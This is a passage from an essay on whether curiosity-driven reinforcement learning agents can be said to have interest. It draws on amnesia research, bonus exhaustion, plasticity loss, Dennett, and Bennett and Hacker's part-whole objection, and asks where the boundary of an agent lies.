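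We can still distinguish agents by whether their later choices can depend on having got to know the workshop, though the opponent has shown that this distinction isn't the same as the one between fixed and changing parameters. The frozen agent with memory is like the online learner with a bonus in this respect, at least until the frozen agent's run ends.

### People who can't form lasting memories

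People with severe anterograde amnesia form few or no new lasting memories. A man with this condition may be absorbed in a jigsaw that he won't recognise tomorrow. Most of us would say he is interested in it, which suggests that interest doesn't require lasting learning.

*Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He had severe amnesia for new events, but his short-term and working memory were intact, so he could keep track of what he was doing. Of the four cases, he is closest to the frozen agent with within-episode memory, rather than the one without memory. K.C. had been a thrill-seeker before the accident and was reserved afterwards, rarely starting a conversation. His injuries were widespread and could have changed his personality in other ways, so this change doesn't show that he lost interest in new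 things because he could no longer remember them.

Amnesia can impair even memory within an episode. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* reports experiments in which patients had to remember how the items in a scene were related. They were severely impaired after only four seconds, even with nothing else to look at during the delay and even when the experimenters had highlighted the important items.

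There is little direct evidence about exploration. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* reports an experiment in which Lucas and colleagues measured the entropy of eye movements, or scanpaths, in three people with amnesia and hippocampal damage. Entropy is low when someone's gaze keeps repeating a few movements between parts of a picture and high when it spreads evenly over many. As a group, the three had significantly higher entropy than people without brain damage. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* gives test scores for two of them. Their IQs were 84 and 94 and their general memory scores were 57 and 63, on scales where the average is 100, so low general ability is unlikely to explain their poor memory.

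Their gaze may have wandered because they couldn't remember where they had already looked, which would fit the idea that exploration needs memory to direct it. But an evenly spread gaze isn't necessarily a curious one, and three people is a very small sample.

Animal experiments bear more directly on whether interest fades. Rats often stop at a junction and look each way before choosing. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, rats that had undergone a sham operation did this more before they had found the location of a reward than after. Rats with hippocampal damage did it about equally often before and after, just as the frozen policy's choices don't change once the workshop is familiar. However, the damaged rats also chose worse on this task, so they may not have remembered finding the reward. The rats were also searching for a reward, so their behaviour may reveal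 little about interest that doesn't depend on reward.

Another test offers an animal a familiar object and a new one. In *Presenilin-1 Dependent Neurogenesis Regulates Hippocampal Learning and Memory*, seven control mice preferred the new object both three and six months after an injection. Eight mice whose injection reduced the activity of a gene in newly formed brain cells showed no preference. Both objects may have seemed new to them, which would be a failure of memory with interest intact, or neither may have attracted them. The share of time they spent on each object can't distinguish these explanations. The total time they spent exploring would be more informative.

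None of these studies measured whether a person with amnesia loses interest in something over a few minutes and regains it after forgetting. An experimenter could test this with the task that *The hippocampus and exploration* describes, in which people move a small window over a hidden grid of pictures, showing which ones they choose to look at. If someone with amnesia gradually stopped returning to a picture, then explored it as eagerly as at first an hour later, she would behave like the frozen agent with memory when its run restarts.

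### When the bonus runs out

An online learner with a bonus can reach a point where almost nothing is new and the bonus, though never zero, is too small to matter. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a room, 10,000 visits bring a total of about 200, or 0.02 per visit, and the last visit brings only 0.01. Viteri and colleagues note that under a bonus of this kind, every policy in their alarm environment has an infinite total return but a long-run average of zero.

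In a building where every room has a count of 10,000, this learner goes right half the time, just as it would if an engineer had turned the bonus off. The two agents still differ, because if a builder adds a cellar, the learner with a bonus will get a reward of 1 on its first visit and begin to prefer the way there, while the learner without a bonus will get nothing. An agent whose bonus has run out is therefore like someone who knows her house thoroughly and isn't interested in any of its rooms at the moment, but still has the tendency to become interested in a new one.

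That is a reason to regard an exhausted bonus as a success, provided it ran out because the agent had learned what there was to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends bonuses designed to run out this way. A bonus can also shrink too early. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trains agents that combine vision and language on tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, adds a reset to prevent this. Agents without the reset learned reasonably well at first but did worse later in training. An agent that keeps updating with almost no bonus may lose skills as well as interest, as the Mario agent perhaps did on Level 3.

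### When a learner can no longer learn

A learner can also lose the ability to learn while its updates continue, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, where a learner loses what it has already learned. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) shows loss of plasticity in a simulated walking robot trained with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm. The robot's performance fell sharply as its environment kept changing. With a modified algorithm, the robot performed almost as well throughout as it had at the start.

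Curiosity may make the problem worse, because the bonus keeps changing what the agent is supposed to pursue. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested this in a U-shaped maze with no task reward. Their agent learns to estimate the novelty it can reach, and a policy follows that estimate. As the agent explored, a growing share of its neurons became dormant, or hardly active compared with the others. Eventually the policy stopped reaching new parts of the maze.

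Their remedy is to mix some fresh random parameters into the network at regular intervals:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

Here θ₀ is a new random set of parameters and λ is the strength of the reset. With λ at 0.2, a parameter of 0.5 and a new random value of −0.5 would combine to give 0.3. Diaz-Bone and colleagues apply the reset only to the novelty estimate and the exploring policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task's reward. Stronger resets kept more neurons active and let the agent cover much more of the maze.

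The stalled agent is an online learner with a bonus by our definition, since its bonus module and its updates are both running. Yet it keeps pursuing an out-of-date target, much as the frozen policy keeps heading for a workshop it has already explored. Fading therefore depends on whether updates can still change the agent's choices, which our definition does not require.

It is unclear how many learners end up like this. According to *AltNet* (2025), researchers still don't know precisely what causes loss of plasticity, and they usually infer it from a decline in performance. Most of the remedies the paper lists either constrain the network's parameters during training or reset some of its neurons. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments exaggerated the problem by switching abruptly between tasks, and finds that gradual change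 largely avoids it.

Abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, learned it less well after the first round of languages, and one with 83 million did so after the seventh. The number of training blocks before the decline grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so a model ten times larger would train for only about 6.7 times as many blocks before declining. Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined eventually. The changes were small, often a percent or so, and these models had no curiosity bonus, but the results suggest that long training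 can make any such network less able to learn.

In reinforcement learning, the timing and cause of plasticity loss seem to depend on the setting. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. The loss was greatest early in training. Noise sped it up in harder tasks but could help prevent it in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main cause of failure was unstable value learning. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. How an agent explores can therefore affect whether it can still learn from what it finds.

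Plasticity declines gradually, so the capacity to lose interest does too. An engineer could measure that capacity by how much a fixed number of visits to the workshop changes the agent's probability of choosing it. Sixty visits lower that probability from 97% to 40% in the healthy two-door learner. If they lowered it only to 95% in an older network, that network would differ from the frozen agent without memory by just two percentage points, even though its parameters were changing at every step.

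## Whether interest could belong to the whole agent rather than a part

The healthy two-door learner loses its attraction to the workshop because several of its parts work in turn. The policy takes the agent through the right door, the bonus module returns a smaller bonus than last time, and an update lowers the preference for that door. So it may be a mistake to look for interest in any one part. When a woman is absorbed in a detective story, we say that she is interested in it, not that a region of her brain is.

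### Two ways to explain behaviour

In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of explaining what people do. A personal explanation applies psychological terms to the whole person, as in "She stayed up late because she wanted to know who did it." A subpersonal explanation applies them to parts of her, such as a subsystem that stores the clues and another that compares them. Drayson writes in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that psychologists in the 1960s were already dividing an ability such as seeing depth into simpler abilities and assigning each one to a subsystem. Dennett wanted to show that this was a legitimate way to do psychology.

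A curious agent's behaviour allows both kinds of explanation. We can say that the agent turned right to find out about the workshop, or that its forward model had predicted the workshop badly on earlier visits. Drayson stresses that Dennett's distinction is between kinds of explanation and leaves open what they refer to. Dänzer, in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, likewise applies it to statements rather than to things in the world. On this reading, the distinction doesn't rule out asking where interest resides, because a statement about the agent and a statement about its network could describe the same state.

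Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, argues that mental causation is visible only at the personal level. Drayson reports that Hornsby and like-minded philosophers think a personal explanation shows why an action made sense to a rational agent, and deny that personal and sub-personal explanations differ simply in whether they describe wholes or parts. By that standard, "it went right to find out about the workshop" explains the agent's choice only if the agent acts for reasons. It is doubtful that an agent that compares two stored numbers does, even when considered as a whole. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, argues instead that there appears to be no personal level at all. If he is right, the way we talk about the woman with her book gives us no reason to stop examining parts.

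### The part-whole objection

Bennett and Hacker, a neuroscientist and a philosopher, object to subpersonal psychology itself. In their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", ascribing to a part something that makes sense only of the whole. They say that thinking, knowing and wanting belong to a person rather than her brain, just as flying belongs to an aeroplane rather than its engines.

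Bennett and Hacker's reason is that we learn words like "think" and "want" by learning what behaviour justifies using them. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say she thinks the cat is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't toddle over, look under the sofa or seem puzzled when there is no cat. A person can want something without showing it, so Bennett and Hacker don't require the behaviour on every occasion, only that it make sense to describe the thing as behaving in that way.

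The objection doesn't depend on people being more than machines. Bennett and Hacker point out that Dennett once denied that pain is a property of the brain for a different reason, namely that brain processes are mechanical and pains are not. But even in a clock, which is entirely mechanical, what the clock does differs from what its pulley does. A similar objection could therefore apply to a program and its modules.

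They also think that some descriptions of parts are correct. A leg can hurt, and a stomach can digest food. They accept that neuroscientists can discover which parts of the brain are involved when someone thinks, but deny that this reveals where the thinking happens. If someone asks where a man thought up an argument, the answer is "in the library". By analogy, the agent's interest would be wherever the agent is, and engineers could still ask which modules are involved in it.

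### Do the replies work for software?

Dennett replied that a part may behave enough like a person to justify using the same words. It is a mistake to call hydrogen wet on the grounds that water is, but only because the two differ in that respect. He compared the brain's parts to a young child who "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child can at least point to her father's office and say "in there" when someone asks where the doctor is. They also doubted that saying part of a brain "sort of" believes something explains much.

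With software, we can check the resemblance directly. The two-door agent's bonus module is a list of visit counts and the rule 1/√n. It responds to novelty, as an interested person does, but it doesn't go anywhere or choose anything. Dennett's reply therefore supports calling it a novelty detector but gives little support to calling it interested. The policy is a better candidate because it chooses the actions we would take as signs of interest.

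Critics also accused subpersonal psychology of explaining one intelligent being by putting smaller ones inside it, which would need explaining in turn. Dennett answered that each layer of parts can be less intelligent than the one above, until the parts are so simple that nobody needs psychological terms to describe them. This reply applies fully to software. Random network distillation, for example, computes its bonus using two networks, a subtraction and a square, and an engineer can inspect every step.

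Bennett and Hacker think it is wrong to say that a computer literally remembers or calculates. Unlike saying this of a brain, they don't consider it a part-whole mistake, because the computer isn't part of something that does remember. Attributing interest to the whole agent rather than a module wouldn't satisfy them, since on their view the whole agent isn't interested either.

They do allow scientists to introduce new concepts. "Interest-like" is one, and its four marks refer to causes and effects, not to the behaviour of a living creature. A module can have an interest-like state without anyone misusing the word "interest", as long as nobody concludes that the module is interested in the ordinary sense. The term also avoids the complaint about "sort of" believing, because each mark can be tested. For example, an engineer can raise the workshop's visit count and see whether the agent's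 choices change. The part-whole objection is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that an interest-like state can't belong to a part.

### The argument for the loop

The four marks also give a positive argument for the whole agent. An interest-like state needs all four, and no single part of the agent seems to have them all, but the loop of bonus, update and action does. So if anything in the agent is interest-like, it is a state of that loop.

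The claim that no single part has all four marks of interest holds best for an ordinary actor-critic agent. Its bonus comes too late to affect the action that produced it, its critic never chooses an action, and its policy, if frozen and without memory, can't lose a preference. The claim is false of some other agents. In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' simulated rat, a single calculation seems to have all four marks, so we don't need to appeal to a larger loop.

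The claim can be challenged even for the actor-critic agent. The policy's preference for the right door fades during training, and the bonus module and the updates may only cause this fading, as a warm kitchen melts an ice cube without being part of it. If so, the preference has all four marks by itself as long as it is in suitable surroundings.

A defender of the loop can reply that interest has to fade because the agent is getting to know the object. If an engineer lowered the preference by editing one number, that wouldn't count. Only the bonus module and the updates connect the preference with the workshop's familiarity, so the right kind of fading depends on all three. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the loop is necessary, not that the loop is part of interest. The owner's hand is likewise necessary for opening Lewis's bicycle lock, but it isn't part of the lock's being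 open.

One compromise draws on the philosopher William Lycan, who, as Drayson reports, identifies a person's belief with her property of having a certain state of affairs in one or more of her subsystems. The belief is hers, even if that state is in only one part of her. We could similarly say that the agent is interested in the workshop when its policy favors the way there and the rest of the agent reduces that preference as the workshop becomes familiar. The interest then belongs to the whole agent, and we can still say what each part contributes. This seems the best version of the view, partly because it doesn't require the bonus module, the update or the policy to be interested in anything.

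### One state in several parts and at several times

Four marks in four places don't always make up one state. Suppose one museum guard loves a painting and a second guard, who never liked it, slowly gets used to it. The two guards show attraction and growing familiarity, but neither guard's interest has faded. In the curious agent, the marks concern the same object, and one leads to another. The workshop's falling bonus lowers the agent's preference for the door to the workshop. If the bonus module counted visits to the workshop while the updates changed only the agent's preference for jumping, the marks would be unconnected, as they are in the two guards.

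Psychologists already describe some motives as combinations. Barto cites a formula based on the work of Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates:

central motive state = internal state × incentive factor

Motivation can be modelled as the product of an internal state, such as hunger, and an incentive factor, such as how tasty some food is. If either is 0, so is the motivation. For interest, the internal state could be how little the agent knows, and the incentive factor could be the features of the thing in front of it. If interest works this way, we shouldn't expect to find all of it in one place.

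Time is a harder problem, because the loop may take a long time to complete. Many agents finish a whole run before the program computes any bonuses, so the rest of the loop isn't running when the agent chooses a door. This alone doesn't rule out a single state. Interest always takes time to fade, and a thermostat is still regulating a room in the minutes between clicks. When the agent chooses, the other parts have to be in place, and they have to respond later to what it does.

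A slow loop does resemble interest less, however. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When Mollenauer tested some of them without first depriving them of food, they ran more slowly straight away, without having to eat the food and find it less rewarding. The two-door learner can't adjust this way. After the workshop's visit count jumps, it has to go back and collect the smaller bonus many times before its preference changes much. There is no sharp point at which a loop becomes too slow, but one that responded to a visit only after a million further steps would barely count as the agent losing interest.

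The loop also includes the building, because the module can compute a bonus only after the agent acts and the workshop appears on its screen. If everything needed to complete the loop were part of what is interested, the workshop would be part of what is interested in the workshop. The argument therefore needs an independent way to decide where the agent ends.

### Inside the agent or inside the organism

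In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles. It also includes the computation of reward, even when this happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the agent's task. An agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task. The agent may still know exactly how its reward works, because the boundary depends only on what it can control.

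By this rule, the bonus module is outside the agent. The two-door agent can lower the workshop's bonus by going there, but it can't set it directly. The loop then consists of an agent and part of its environment, so it would be wrong to call it the whole agent.

Barto draws a second, larger boundary around what he calls the organism. Inside it are the reinforcement-learning agent and an internal environment, which contains the source of reward along with memories, knowledge and bodily conditions such as blood sugar. Singh and colleagues (2010) use the same picture in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, where all reward comes from the internal environment. When someone pats a dog on the head, for example, the reward signal arises inside the dog.

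This doesn't contradict the textbook, since both accounts place the computation of reward outside the agent. We only have to choose which whole we mean when we ask whether "it" is interested. With a person or a dog, we normally mean the organism. It would be odd to say that a woman's appetite belongs to her environment just because she can't change it at will.

The larger boundary also suits a curiosity bonus better than it suits a game score. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, notes that external reward is no puzzle in machine learning, because a researcher designs it to specify what the agent should achieve. Nothing outside an animal awards it points, so she assumes that minds like ours "subpersonally assign" rewards to what they sense. A curiosity bonus falls between the two. An engineer chose the formula 1/√n, but the number it gives for the workshop depends on where this agent has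 been. Barto similarly says that novelty and surprise depend on what the agent has already learned.

Software has no skin, so its boundary is less obvious than an animal's. An agent's policy might run on one computer and its bonus module on another in a different city. Barto relies on common sense for the boundary of an organism and admits that it may not be easy to define. A workable rule would be to include whatever keeps a record of the agent's own experience and uses it to change what the agent does. Under this rule, the bonus module and the updates are part of the agent, but the workshop is not, because it stays the same however often the agent visits.

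Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers may treat a step that processes the agent's input as part of the agent or as part of its environment, and that the correct value estimates depend on this choice. Suppose a camera filter makes the hall and the corridor look identical. If the filter is part of the agent, the world contains two different places, and the corridor is worth 0.5 and the hall 0.1. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent encounters only "a passage", which is worth about 0.49 on average because the agent goes right 97.3% of the time. The agent behaves identically under both descriptions, but only the first assigns separate values to the way to the workshop and the way to the store.

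### Turning off the module

Each boundary gives a different answer to what an engineer does to the agent when she removes the bonus module before evaluation.

| Boundary | What it includes | Effect of removing the bonus module |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | The network that chooses actions | The same agent remains |
| Textbook agent | The policy, the value estimates and the updates | The same agent remains, with a different task |
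| Organism | All of these and the bonus module | A reduced agent remains |

Removing an agent's curiosity module is like injuring an organism. A man who loses his sense of smell is still the same man, but he can no longer enjoy the scent of coffee. If the loop view is right, an agent without the module can't have new interests, though it may keep preferences left by its old ones. Engineers usually stop the updates and discard the critic at the same time, which reduces the agent further.

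Copying the policy to another machine differs from removing the module because the original agent may go on training, with its module and its updates, while the copy plays games elsewhere. They can't both be the original agent, and the one that still has all its parts has the better claim. The copy is more like an aeroplane engine fitted to a pump than an aeroplane that has lost its wings. So the same frozen policy could be a reduced agent on the machine where it trained and a different agent on another, even though the two make identical choices. Whether the policy can still respond to familiarity matters more than whether we call it a reduced agent or a different one.

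### Many copies and one learner

In *Never Give Up*, each of the 256 copies of the agent computes its own bonus. Suppose instead that 256 copies of the two-door policy only act. Each makes one run in its own copy of the building and sends a record of it to a central learner. The learner keeps a single set of visit counts, computes all the bonuses, and sends a new policy back to every copy.

In the first round, about 249 copies go right and 7 go left. The workshop's count rises from 4 to 253 and the corridor's from 100 to 349, while the hall and the store reach 107. The doors are now worth

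right: 1/√349 + 0.9 × 1/√253 = 0.11

left: 1/√107 + 0.9 × 1/√107 = 0.18

If the learner trains until the preferences match these values, every copy will go right only 32% of the time in the next round. Even the seven that went left, which may never have seen the workshop, will lose their attraction to it because other copies explored it.

| Where interest resides | What is interested in the workshop |
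|---|---|
| Bonus module | The learner, because it computes the bonus |
| Value estimates | Each copy, if it chooses by comparing values; otherwise at most the learner |
| Policy | Each copy, so there are 256 interests of the same kind |
| Whole loop | The system of copies and learner, which has one interest |
| No machine, as Bennett and Hacker hold | Nothing |

A copy without memory acts on the preference but can't lose it by exploring. The learner records that the workshop has become familiar but takes no actions itself. It adds up visits, adjusts two numbers and sends out new policies, which influence later actions. In that respect it could be compared to an editor who sends reporters to a town until she has read enough about it, though an editor understands the reports and the learner doesn't.

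The whole system comes closest to having all four marks. It is drawn to the workshop, sends most of its copies there, and stops favouring it as visits accumulate, all without any points. Since there are 256 workshops, the object of this interest must be whatever the learner counts as the same room, rather than one particular room. If one workshop had an unusual machine that the counts didn't register, the system would lose its attraction to that workshop along with the rest.

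Suppose a single agent makes 256 runs in a row before the learner updates its policy, and remembers nothing from one run to the next. The learner would receive the same kind of record as it would from 256 copies in separate buildings, and could produce the same new policy. Anyone who thinks that this agent and its learner form one interested whole therefore needs a reason to deny that the 256 copies and their learner do too, even if one interest spread over so many buildings seems absurd. Having a single body might be such a reason, though a body that carries nothing between runs adds little to the loop of acting and learning.

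The answer would change if the copies had within-episode memory. One copy could explore its workshop, return to the doors and go left while the others were still heading to their workshops. Each copy might then have a momentary interest of its own, and the system might have a longer-lasting tendency that shapes all of them. These would be different states, so we would not need to choose between them.

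The loop view has an awkward consequence for copies without memory. Suppose a network cable fails after the first round and one copy never receives the new policy. It still takes the right door 97.3% of the time. On the loop view, it was part of something interested in the workshop only until the cable failed, though nothing inside the copy had changed. A defender can accept this, because the copy's visits no longer affect what it or any other copy will do.
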